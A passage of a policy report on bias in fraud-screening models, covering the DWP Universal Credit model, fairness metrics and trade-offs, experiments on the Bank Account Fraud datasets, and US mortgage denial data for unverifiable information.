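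The figures also depend on the employees being right. If an employee refuses a claimant who cannot find a tenancy agreement in time, DWP counts the claimant as a fraudster and may later train the model on that mistake. Hiding the score prevents employees from relying on it, but does not prevent an employee's distrust of foreign documents from affecting the decision.

### DWP's response

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it to reduce the gaps by age and nationality. The National Audit Office said that people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals were "over referred". DWP reported to a parliamentary committee on the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

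The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could not test for bias by race, sex or disability because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about them. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination". DWP also said that nationality is not a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act, although section 9 of the Act defines race to include nationality.

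The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026. Its report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), says confidential data satisfied the IMA that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model. This rules out the kind of input the Dutch childcare model used, but it does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Amsterdam's first model shows that such a gap can arise without nationality as an input.

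The model's benefits have been small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from DWP's top official, puts the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that employees declined. Schofield argues that DWP's controls as a whole prevented far more fraud. This may be true, but it does little to justify this model in particular.

DWP is nonetheless extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the department was testing a model to choose which existing claims to review, with staff making the decisions. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a member of Parliament asked a month earlier how many claims AI models referred for investigation and what the results were by protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP does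 not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave no figures by group.

### What carries over to mortgages

A mortgage lender could easily make Amsterdam's threshold mistake. If it trains a model on files that reviewers had already found suspicious, perhaps a third of them fraudulent, the scores will be too high for ordinary applications, of which perhaps 1% are fraudulent. The lender should set the threshold using ordinary applications. It should also recheck each group's error rates after launch, especially when the mix of customers changes, such as when falling interest rates bring in people who are refinancing.

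DWP's random checks are worth copying. A lender could add some unflagged applications to those its fraud reviewers examine, without telling them which ones were flagged. This would show how much fraud the model misses, and whether reviewers are harsher on some applicants even when no software has flagged them. It would be harder to do with products that list specific alerts, because the reviewer has to see an alert to clear it, but a second reviewer could check a sample without the list.

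A lender should also measure bias in its human reviewers' decisions, as Amsterdam did, before replacing or supplementing those reviewers with a model. Even a flawed model might be an improvement on reviewers like Citibank's.

The size and direction of the gaps do not carry over to mortgage underwriting. Mortgage applicants usually have a steady income, a credit history and savings for a down payment, unlike many people who need an advance on a benefit. The bias in Amsterdam's model changed direction between two groups of applicants in the same city, so a British ratio of 2.27 is a poor guide to how a mortgage tool treats immigrants in Texas.

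A fraud flag can also do more lasting harm in mortgage lending. A one-day delay in a £570 benefit advance can be serious for someone with no money for food, but the claimant can apply again, whereas a home buyer may lose the house for good.

In the United States, ECOA protects national origin but does not list citizenship, and Regulation B lets lenders consider an applicant's immigration status for some purposes. A gap between citizens and noncitizens like the British one would therefore not prove a violation by itself, although it could be a sign of national origin discrimination.

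Private lenders also have no general duty to answer public records requests, which produced much of the Dutch and British evidence. Similar figures for a mortgage fraud model would probably have to come from a regulator, a lawsuit or a lender that volunteered them.

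## Experiments on bias in models that screen applications for fraud

Lenders publish very little about their fraud models, so the most detailed experiments are on applications for bank accounts. Unlike the Dutch and British audits, these experiments measure how much more fraud a company would miss if it spread its wrong flags more evenly between groups.

### Three measures of fairness

To check whether its fraud tool treats two groups equally, a lender can compare the tool's false positive rate, detection rate (the share of fraudulent applications it flags) or precision between the groups.

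| Measure | The groups are equal if | Who bears the error if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | The tool wrongly flags the same share of honest applicants in each | Honest applicants in the group with the higher rate |
| Detection rate | The tool catches the same share of fraud in each | The lender, and victims of identity theft in the group with the lower rate |
| Precision | A flag is equally likely to be right in each | Flagged applicants in the group with the lower precision, whom reviewers suspect on weaker evidence |

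Detection matters to borrowers because of identity theft. If a tool often misses applications that use older people's stolen identities, more older people will find that someone has taken out a loan in their name. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (2024) treats detection as protection for customers.

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, count more than twenty definitions of fairness in the machine learning literature and note that some are mathematically incompatible. The three measures in the table are incompatible whenever the two groups have different base rates and the tool makes mistakes.

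### Why a tool cannot satisfy all three

The conflict follows from counting applications. Let N be the number of applications from a group, p the group's base rate of fraud, TPR the detection rate, PPV the precision and FPR the false positive rate.

- The group has p × N fraudulent applications, and the tool catches TPR × p × N of them.
- For every fraud it catches, the tool also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV honest applicants. With a precision of 20%, this is 0.8/0.2, or four honest applicants per fraud.
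- The number of wrong flags is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × p × N.
- The group has (1 − p) × N honest applicants. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In an invented example, a fraud-screening tool screens two groups of 10,000 applicants each. Its precision is 20% and its detection rate is 80% for both groups, but 1% of group A's applications are fraudulent, compared with 2% of group B's.

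| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 100 | 200 |
| Frauds caught (80%) | 80 | 160 |
| Honest applicants flagged (four per fraud caught) | 320 | 640 |
| All honest applicants | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| False positive rate | 3.2% | 6.5% |

The tool is equally accurate for both groups by two of the measures, but an honest person in group B is twice as likely to face a fraud review as an honest person in group A. This difference is due to the dishonest members of group B.

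The lender could lower group B's false positive rate to 3.2% by catching only 79 of its 200 frauds instead of 160. It could also reach 3.2% while still catching 160 if it found a way to raise the precision for group B to about 34%, for instance by checking more evidence before flagging anyone. As in Amsterdam, this second approach would make flags more reliable for one group than the other. Under the formula, all three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal, or if the tool makes no wrong flags or catches no fraud.

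*Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* found the same conflict in tests on synthetic card payments. With a single threshold for everyone, the models protected men and women about equally well against fraud, but wrong flags burdened one gender significantly more. When the researchers equalized the ratio of wrong flags between the genders, a significant gap in detection appeared in one of the datasets.

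### Base rates that reviewers create

A lender knows how many applications have been labeled as fraud, but not the true base rate. The number labeled depends on whose files reviewers opened, as the example of Alder and Birch showed. This weakens a defense the lender might make of an unequal tool, which is to use the formula to argue that group B has more wrong flags only because it commits more fraud.

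Mistaken labels can be worse than missing ones. Suppose that fraud is equally common in both groups, at 1%, but reviewers have labeled 100 honest members of group B as fraudsters, perhaps because they could not produce a document in time. The recorded base rate in group B is then 2%. If the model flags 80% of the applications with a fraud label, the lender's report will match the table above, with a precision of 20% and a false positive rate of 6.5%. But half of the 160 people counted as caught frauds were honest, so the real precision is 10% and the real false positive rate is 7.3%. The lender would wrongly conclude that fraud is more common in group B, and would understate how many honest people it had flagged.

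Some lenders already make a similar argument about credit models. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people involved in fair lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. One interviewee's institution compares a model's predictions with the past default rates of Black and white borrowers, and considers the risk low if the model would not widen the gap. This test is fairly reasonable for defaults, because whether a borrower missed a payment doesn't depend on who reviews the file. It would be a poor test for a fraud model, because fraud labels partly reflect whom reviewers distrusted.

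### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Most public experiments on bias in application fraud models use a dataset released by Portuguese academics and staff at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) started with eight months of real online applications for accounts at a large bank. Successful applicants also got a credit card. Fraudsters applied with stolen or invented identities, quickly ran up debt on the card and disappeared.

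To protect applicants' privacy, the team did not publish the real records. It picked 30 inputs, such as whether the phone number was valid and how many people had recently applied from the same postal code, then added random noise and grouped ages and incomes into bands. It then trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates records and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, until the generated records were realistic. Each of the six published datasets contains one million generated applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent.

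The data include age, income and employment status, but not race, ethnicity or national origin. The team focused on age, comparing applicants over 50 with everyone else. Recorded fraud was twice as common among the older group. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks offer them more credit, so the higher rate need not mean that older people are less honest. If so, honest older applicants attract suspicion because they resemble the people criminals impersonate.

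The base dataset imitates the original data. In the other five, the team deliberately changed the pattern of bias.

| Dataset | Younger and older applicants | Fraud rate, younger and older | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% and 23% | 0.9% and 1.8% | The bank's real applications |
| Variant I | 90% and 10% | 1.1% and 1.1% | A very small minority |
| Variant II | 50% and 50% | 0.4% and 1.9% | A large gap in base rates |
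| Variant III | 50% and 50% | 1.1% and 1.1% | Fraud that is easier to spot in one group |
| Variant IV | 50% and 50% | 0.3% and 1.7%, then 1.5% for both | Past records that exaggerate one group's fraud |
| Variant V | 50% and 50% | 1.1% and 1.1% | Fraud that is easier to spot in one group, until fraudsters adapt |

The team trained 100 models on the first six months of each dataset and tested them on the last two. All used LightGBM, a common program that combines many small decision trees, and none took fairness into account. The team set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants, a limit that Feedzai's clients often impose, and measured how much fraud it caught. The team measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two age groups' false positive rates by the higher, so 1 means the rates are equal.

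On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud scored about 0.3 for fairness, meaning they were more than three times as likely to flag an honest older applicant as an honest younger one. Given the mix of ages, flagging 5% of honest applicants overall works out to roughly 3% of the younger ones and 11% of the older ones.

The difference in base rates explains only part of the higher false positive rate for older applicants. By the formula, doubling the base rate would roughly double the false positive rate if precision and detection were equal, so the models must also have been less precise or more aggressive toward older applicants. Results on the variants also suggest that base rates are only part of the explanation. Many models, but not all, were fairer on Variant I, where the base rates were equal. On Variant II, where the gap in base rates was much larger, the models were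 about as fair as on the base dataset, which surprised the team.

Variant IV is probably the most relevant to lenders with unreliable labels. Models trained on its exaggerated records caught less fraud than models on Variant II, where the gap persisted. The best models on the base dataset were not always the best on Variants IV and V, so a lender can't assume that the model it chose for last year's applications will still be the best this year.

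A wrong flag had harsher consequences here than in mortgage lending, because the bank rejected the applications its model flagged, whereas an underwriter normally reviews a flagged mortgage application.

### What studies found in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still using the 2022 datasets in 2025 and 2026, and no company appears to have published newer data to replace them. The later studies mostly confirm the age gap, but they show that its size depends heavily on the method.

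Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, trained four standard kinds of model on the base dataset. One flagged nobody, and the others flagged older applicants 16 to 53 times as often as younger ones. The models with the most extreme ratios caught almost no fraud and flagged only a handful of people, so their ratios mean little. The model with a ratio of 16 caught about a third of the fraud, and 5% of the applicants it flagged were fraudulent.

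A ratio of 16 is far from the ratio of three that Jesus and colleagues found. Yalcin and colleagues counted all flags, not just wrong ones. Their older group was also only 4% of applicants, compared with 23% in Jesus and colleagues' study, although both teams say they drew the line at 50. The data store ages in bands, so one team may have counted the band that starts at 50 as older and the other as younger. If that explains the difference between the ratios, the models flagged people over 60 much more often than people in their fifties.

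The team also tried an established method for removing bias, which rewrites each application so that the model cannot easily infer the applicant's age group. With fraud at its natural rate of 1.1%, this method flagged nobody. When half of the training examples were fraudulent, it flagged older applicants only about 1.2 times as often as younger ones and caught more than half of the fraud. But a lender that looked only at the ratio between age groups would miss that just 2% of the applicants the method flagged were fraudulent, and that it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of all honest applicants.

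*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) tested newer models on the same data and found that their fairness varied substantially. Its method aims for counterfactual fairness, meaning that an applicant's score should stay the same if their age, and anything their age affects, had been different. The method came close to this with very little loss of accuracy, but did not guarantee equal error rates for the two age groups. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) extended the comparison to income and employment status on all six datasets. In a US lending case, income and employment status would matter mainly as proxies for protected traits.

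Other researchers have used the data to study wrong labels. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) deliberately mislabeled some applications in the older group and tested whether a program could repair the damage. Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, link each application to the ones most similar to it, change labels that look out of place, and bring the groups closer to equal fraud rates. They report a better balance between accuracy and fairness than *Fair-OBNC* achieved, especially when many labels were wrong. They also cite earlier work showing that forcing equal rates on wrong labels without allowing for the errors can make a model less fair.

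Researchers can check whether these repairs work because they introduced the label errors themselves. A lender does not know which of its labels are wrong, and bringing the groups' fraud rates closer together would also hide any real difference between them.

### Fairness constraints during training

An engineer can build fairness into a model's training. Normally, the training program adjusts the model to minimize its errors. With a fairness constraint, the program also adds a penalty whenever the false positive rates of two groups differ by more than a set amount, and it increases the penalty until the gap is within that limit.

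Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, built this into LightGBM. They tested it on over 500,000 real bank account applications, again with a limit of 5% on wrong flags. For each method, they trained 100 models and chose the one with the best combined score, which gave fraud detection three times as much weight as fairness between age groups.

| Method | Fraud caught | Lower false positive rate as a share of the higher |
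|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LightGBM | 61.1% | 67% |
| FairGBM | 65.9% | 88% |
| Older method, random search | 37.4% | 85% |
| Older method, grid search | 23.7% | 98% |

Surprisingly, the constrained model caught more fraud than the ordinary one. This is probably because the combined score gave higher marks to ordinary models that had given up some detection to be a little fairer, while FairGBM did not have to. When the team cared almost entirely about detection, the two methods caught about the same amount of fraud and FairGBM was still fairer, so the constraint caused little or no extra missed fraud in this test. The older methods gave up far more detection, with the fairest of them missing 76 of every 100 frauds, compared with 34 for FairGBM. Feedzai staff developed FairGBM, so an independent comparison would be useful.

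Equalizing false positive rates also leaves other gaps in place. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested existing remedies on four standard datasets, none of them about fraud, and found that they moved unfairness from one measure to another without reducing the total. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) compared ways of adjusting trained models, also on data unrelated to fraud, and found that none was best in every case.

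### Separate thresholds for each group

A simpler remedy is to leave the model unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. M Y, Ravindran and colleagues at Adobe did this for online payments in *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022). Their fraud model did not use the customer's country, but it wrongly flagged customers from some countries far more often than others. They tried a range of thresholds for each country, discarded those that gave an unusually high false positive rate, and kept the best of the rest. This narrowed the gaps between countries in both false positives and missed fraud.

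Separate thresholds usually catch fewer frauds than a single threshold. In an invented example, a lender has 2,000 older applicants, 40 of them fraudulent, and 8,000 younger ones, 80 of them fraudulent. With a single threshold, it catches 28 frauds in the older group and 40 in the younger group, and wrongly flags 216 older applicants (11% of the legitimate ones) and 238 younger applicants (3%). It then raises the threshold for older applicants and lowers it for younger ones until it wrongly flags 4.6% of the legitimate applicants in each group. The total number of wrong flags is still 454, but the lender might catch 20 frauds in the older group and 45 in the younger group, three fewer in total.

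The loss occurs because the older applicants whom the lender stops flagging all had higher fraud scores than any of the younger applicants it starts flagging. If the scores are accurate, the newly flagged applicants are less likely to have committed fraud. But if the model overstates older applicants' risk, for example because of bad labels, separate thresholds could catch more fraud.

Cruz and colleagues point out in the FairGBM paper that shifting thresholds works with any model that produces a score and can equalize the groups exactly on the data used to set the thresholds. A lender could therefore apply it to a score it buys from a vendor. They add that it can reduce accuracy more than building fairness into training does.

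In US lending, the main obstacle to using separate thresholds is legal. Suppose a lender tried to offset a model's bias against Hispanic applicants by flagging white applicants at a score of 900 and Hispanic applicants at 930. If a white applicant and a Hispanic applicant had identical files and scores of 915, the lender would flag only the white applicant, solely because of ethnicity. That is disparate treatment on its face, even though the purpose is to correct a bias.

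Age is a partial exception. Regulation B lets lenders judging creditworthiness count age in favor of applicants who are 62 or older. It is less clear that this rule covers a fraud check, and the rule would not help applicants in their fifties.

Most lenders could not apply separate thresholds by race, because they do not know applicants' race. Regulation B generally forbids them to ask about it (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). Mortgage lenders are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many of them to collect the data, but they still cannot safely use it to decide whom to flag.

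Many lenders also avoid constraints during training, which look safer because the finished model does not need data on anyone's race. Black and colleagues found that lenders tend to interpret the ban on disparate treatment as a ban on any use of protected traits while building a model. Academics are generally more willing to use such data to reduce bias, but regulators have not fully approved the methods.

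### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The remaining option is to build many models and pick a fairer one. This can work because there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with a larger disparate impact than others (*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, 2024). The lender needs the protected trait only to compare the finished models. Under disparate impact law, a model found this way can be the less discriminatory alternative that a lender should have used.

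In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) ran the largest such search on fraud data. They trained over 10,000 models on the real bank account applications, varying the type of model, its settings and the share of fraud in the training data. Some searches aimed only to catch the most fraud, while others also rewarded equal false positive rates across age groups. All limited the false positive rate to 5%. The last column of the table, converted from the paper's fairness scores, shows how many times as often the model wrongly flagged applicants in the worse-treated age group as in the better-treated one.

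| Search program | Looks for fairness? | Fraud caught | Wrong flags, worse-treated group relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | No | 68.4% | 2.8 times |
| Random search | No | 68.1% | 2.2 times |
| Fairband, automatic balance | Yes | 64.0% | 1.3 times |
| Fair TPE | Yes | 59.2% | 1.3 times |
| Fairband, fixed balance | Yes | 52.6% | 1.2 times |

A bank that switched from Hyperband's model to the automatic Fairband model would miss about four more frauds in every 100 but shrink the gap between age groups from 2.8 times to 1.3 times. Using the fixed balance instead would shrink the gap slightly further, but the bank would miss another 11 frauds in every 100.

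Switching to the automatic Fairband model would also let the bank approve 411 more honest older applicants a month. But both models wrongly flag about 5% of honest applicants overall, so the bank would presumably reject a similar number of honest younger applicants instead.

Whether a lender can accept catching four fewer frauds in every 100 depends on how strictly it defines "serves the same business need". According to Black and colleagues, a few firms generate thousands of credit models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. The automatic Fairband model fails that standard because it catches 6% less fraud than Hyperband's model. The random search model passes, with a shortfall of less than half a percent, and still cuts the gap from 2.8 times to 2.2. That reduction was luck, because the random search did not optimize for fairness.

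Many lenders are stricter than that. Interviewees described modeling teams that would accept no loss of accuracy, including some that argued a change of 0.000001 in an accuracy score was meaningful. One interviewee asked why companies let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it but would not accept the same loss to reduce discrimination. A fraud model's accuracy changes from month to month as fraudsters adapt, so a lender can infer little about next year from a very small loss on last year's data.

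Most interviewees' firms also search fairly crudely, by deleting one input at a time and retraining. This is sometimes enough. Hurlin and colleagues found that giving everyone the same value for a single input could remove a gender gap in a credit scoring model for retail borrowers with little loss of accuracy. Deleting one input is less likely to work when others carry the same information, as when a recently issued Social Security number and a short credit file both indicate that an applicant is an immigrant.

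### When a lender can stop searching

Lenders object that a search for less discriminatory models could go on forever, since the next model might always be fairer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. The lender first sets the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of training another model. After training each model, it calculates an upper limit on the improvement it can expect from one more, and stops when that limit falls below the minimum it set.

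The limit on the expected improvement from the next model is the highest plausible chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the most it could improve on it. With 95% confidence and no assumptions about the models, the formula gives a chance of at most about 11% after 60 models. If the fairest model so far has a gap of 4 percentage points between groups, the next one can reduce the gap by at most 4 points, so the expected improvement is at most about 0.45 points. After 1,000 models, with the same gap, it is at most about 0.04 points.

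On datasets that included US mortgage applications, the expected gain from training another model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. None of these models was trained to predict fraud. The result covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a lender that stopped at 60 models might still do better with different inputs or cleaner labels.

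A lender that searches through many models can also end up choosing one that did well by chance. If it tests each model on 1,000 honest applicants from a minority group, a model with a true false positive rate of 5% will usually have a measured rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The model that looks fairest out of 60 is therefore likely to look fairer than it is. The lender should choose the model on one set of applications and report its fairness on another.

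### Obstacles inside lenders

Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, which makes it harder to search for less biased ones. Black and colleagues describe firms where a separate team tests the model and may tell the builders only that they must change it, without showing them the analysis. One institution gives its builders a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because running it 150 times could reveal almost as much as the data on race itself.

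Some lenders may also not test for the age bias that the bank account experiments found. One engineer told Black and colleagues that firms mostly test credit models for race and sex bias because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also covers other traits. A lender with this policy could run a thorough search and still use a fraud model that wrongly flags older applicants three times as often as younger ones.

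A lender that buys its fraud scores from a vendor usually cannot retrain the model. It can still ask competing vendors for error rates by group, or run their products on the same past applications and compare the results.

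## What United States mortgage data show about failed verification

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires US mortgage lenders to report the outcome of almost every application they receive, along with the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and age. Congress passed it in 1975 out of concern that banks were refusing to lend in minority neighborhoods. The data do not include fraud flags, but they show which applicants lenders turned down because they could not verify information. A mistaken fraud flag can lead to this kind of denial for an honest applicant.

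### What lenders report

*The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) reports that HMDA data cover about 95% of US mortgage activity. The newest records, for 2025, come from about 4,768 lenders and became public on March 31, 2026 (Orrick, *CFPB announces 2025 HMDA mortgage lending data now available*, 2026). Regulators use the data in fair lending examinations (CFPB, *FFIEC Publishes 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending*, 2024).

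Each record describes one application and how it ended. The lender may have made the loan, denied the application, or closed the file because it was incomplete. The applicant may have withdrawn or turned down an approved loan. For a denial, the lender picks up to four reasons from a list of eight, or chooses "other" and writes its own. The list includes "unverifiable information" and "credit application incomplete".

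Testing for bias is easier with mortgages than with credit cards because mortgage lenders ask applicants about their race. In the Citibank case, the CFPB had to use surnames to guess who was Armenian. Mortgage data are still incomplete, though. García and Garriga found usable race or ethnicity information for about 85% of applications, and some of that information comes from a loan officer's observation or the applicant's surname.

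The public version of the data also leaves out credit scores, which regulators and Federal Reserve researchers can see in a confidential version. Using the public data, García and Garriga found that a lender was 7.8 percentage points more likely to deny a Black applicant than a white applicant with similar recorded finances. With credit scores and other details included, the gap was 2 points in a slightly different sample.

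Published denial rates also depend on which applications the researcher counts. For 2024, NCLC's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025) gives rates of 27.4% for Black, 20.1% for Hispanic and 14.0% for white applicants. *Inside the 2024 HMDA Data*, from the mortgage bankers' trade group publication MBA NewsLink, counts only home-purchase loans and gives 18% for Black and 9% for white applicants. In both, the denial rate for Black applicants is about twice the rate for white applicants.

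### Denials for unverifiable information

Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, broke down denial reasons by group in *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities*, using the confidential data for 2018–21. Their sample was limited to applications for 30-year conventional loans to buy a main home that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's underwriting requirements. Lenders cited an incomplete application in 21.2% of denials and unverifiable information in 12.4%. Among denied Asian applicants, the shares were 24.1% and 18.0%.

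Lenders can cite "unverifiable information" as a denial reason when an employer does not return a call, but also when they find something the applicant has not explained, such as an undisclosed loan or a large transfer into a bank account. Fraud software looks for these things, so lenders could easily cite this reason for a flag that nobody cleared.

The table compares denied applicants with denied white applicants who had similar incomes, credit scores, debts and loans.

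| Denied applicants | Lender cited unverifiable information | Lender cited an incomplete application |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.7 points more often | 0.1 points less often |
| Latino | 3.8 points more often | 2.8 points less often |
| Black | 0.7 points more often | 1.8 points less often |

Among denied applicants, lenders cited unverifiable information about 36% more often for both Asian and Latino applicants than for white ones. The difference among all applicants is probably larger, because lenders also deny these groups more often. If a lender denied 10% of Asian applicants and 8% of white ones, and cited this reason in a 36% higher share of the Asian denials, Asian applicants would be 70% more likely to be turned down for it.

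The pattern fits the guess that immigrants have more trouble documenting their income and savings, since Asian and Latino people in the United States are much more likely than Black or white people to have been born abroad. But the data do not record where applicants were born. Lenders rarely gave immigration itself as the reason for a denial. Terms such as "permanent resident" appeared in the written explanations for only 1.2–1.3% of denials of Asian and Latino applicants.

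The public files include denial reasons, so anyone can calculate newer raw shares, but repeating the adjustment for credit scores requires the confidential data. Repeating that adjustment would be worthwhile because forging documents has become much easier since 2021, and lenders may now be more suspicious of genuine documents.

### Gaps that remain after automated underwriting

The best evidence on whether lenders treat similar applicants differently comes from *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, by the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024). They used confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate loans to buy or refinance a home the borrower would live in. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2025.

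Each application in the sample had gone through an automated underwriting system, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. The system predicts whether the borrower will default and recommends whether to approve the loan. It does not use race, ethnicity or neighborhood, and the lender can overrule it. The economists could therefore compare a lender's decision with a recommendation made without data on the applicant's race.

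The analysis started with the raw gap in denial rates and adjusted it in steps. Gaps are in percentage points relative to white applicants, whose denial rate was 8%.

| Comparison | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Applicants with the same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also allowing for credit score, debts, income, down payment, lender, county and month | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
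| Gap in the automated recommendation itself, after the same allowances | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The third row shows what the study calls "excess denials". Multiplied by the number of applicants in each group, these come to about 27,000 applications over two years. A study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s found excess denials of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants, so the gap has probably shrunk a lot.

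The last row helps explain the remaining gaps. Black applicants got worse recommendations than white applicants who looked the same in the HMDA data, so the two groups must have differed in something the system had data on and the economists did not, such as savings. Hispanic and Asian applicants got almost the same recommendations as comparable white applicants, but lenders still denied them more often.

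### The part verification plays

Lenders denied about 7% of the applications that the automated system had recommended for approval. Verification is a likely reason, because much of it happens after the recommendation. The system takes the stated income largely as given, and the underwriter then checks it. Among applications recommended for approval, the adjusted gaps in denial rates were 1.8 percentage points for Black applicants, 1.3 for Asian applicants and 0.8 for Hispanic applicants.

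Bhutta and colleagues also calculated how much each denial reason contributed to the excess denials, using the first reason each lender listed. "Verification" and "incomplete" together accounted for a substantial share of the excess in all three groups, and mattered most for Asian and Hispanic applicants. This is consistent with the Minneapolis figures on unverifiable information, but the two studies are not independent because they use some of the same years and records.

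The economists could not tell whether the stated reasons were true, and a lender that discriminates is unlikely to admit it. Citibank's reviewers, for example, wrote "possible credit abuse". Even if the reasons were true, there are several possible explanations. The applicants might have had documents that were harder to check, or have received less help from the loan officer. The software flags on their applications might have been wrong more often, or more of them might have misstated something.

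There is some evidence for the second explanation. In a national survey of people who got mortgages, an average of 21% said they had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. Black borrowers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to say this than similar white borrowers, and 4.5 points more likely to have a closing postponed. Hispanic borrowers were 2.8 points more likely to redo paperwork, while the difference for Asian borrowers was too small to be sure of. Fraud reviews can cause both kinds of delay, but so can poor organization at the lender.

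The same survey gives a reason to doubt that lenders routinely refuse to count minority borrowers' real income. If they did, these borrowers should have reported more often than white borrowers that they earned more than the lender had recorded. Asian and Hispanic borrowers reported this less often. However, the survey covered only people whose loans went through, so it excluded applicants who lost a home purchase because they were wrongly suspected.

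### Strict lenders and fraud tools

Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the excess denials overstate disparate treatment, mainly based on a comparison of the 100 largest lenders. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied white applicants with similar finances, and found that the strictest lenders had the largest denial gaps between white and minority applicants. The Black–white gap was 0.7 points at the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third. The economists infer that strict lenders apply tougher standards to everyone, on things like savings that the data do not include, and that minority applicants fail those standards more often.

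This is a good argument against the idea that individual underwriters are simply prejudiced, but a much weaker one against a biased fraud tool, which could produce the same pattern. Suppose one lender has no fraud software, and another buys a program that leads it to turn down 1% of honest white applicants and 3% of honest Asian ones. The second lender will look 1 point stricter and its Asian–white gap will be 2 points larger, even if the applicants' finances are identical.

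The economists also found that stricter lenders' loans defaulted less often, which suggests that the extra standards have some value. They tested this only on loans that the government insures or guarantees through its housing and veterans' programs. Lower defaults do not rule out bias, since a tool that stopped some real fraud while wrongly flagging too many Asian applicants would also reduce defaults. The study tested for disparate treatment, while a biased fraud tool would more often raise a question of disparate impact. Bhutta and colleagues say that strict standards may not be fully justified when the government bears most of the credit risk.

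Online lenders, which automate more of the process, had a gap for Black applicants about 1.9 points larger than other lenders' gap. The economists had expected online lenders to have a smaller gap if human prejudice were the cause. Biased software could explain the result, but online lenders' gaps were not clearly larger than other lenders' for Asian and Hispanic applicants, whose excess denials involve verification most. The evidence for a link to fraud tools is therefore weak.

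*The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, a Minneapolis Fed study, found the lowest denial rates and the smallest racial gaps at independent mortgage companies and lenders that sell most of their loans. These lenders have the most repurchase risk, which complicates the idea that fear of having to repurchase loans makes lenders refuse hard-to-verify applicants. However, they also depend on making many loans.

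### What the records leave out

Little of a fraud review reaches the mortgage data. For example, the software might wrongly flag the claim by the retired teacher moving to Florida that the new house will be a main home.

| What happens next | What the lender reports |
|---|---|
| The underwriter clears the flag in an afternoon | Loan made |
| The underwriter clears it after three weeks, and the teacher loses a low interest rate | Loan made |
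| The underwriter does not believe the teacher | Denied, probably for "unverifiable information" or "other" |
| The teacher cannot find a document in time | Denied as incomplete, or file closed as incomplete |
| The teacher gives up | Application withdrawn |

A landlord who really was lying could produce any of the same records. Nothing in them identifies the software, or whether there was any.

Withdrawals are the largest blind spot. In the Minneapolis data, 15.2% of Asian, 15.0% of Black and 13.1% of Latino applicants withdrew before a decision, compared with 11.6% of white applicants. Lenders closed another 2.7% of Asian, 2.3% of Black and 2.0% of Latino applications as incomplete, compared with 1.3% of white applications. The article's text says that withdrawn and closed applications are slightly more common among white applicants, but its figures show the opposite. People withdraw for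 many reasons, such as finding a better rate, so the gap in withdrawals may have nothing to do with verification.

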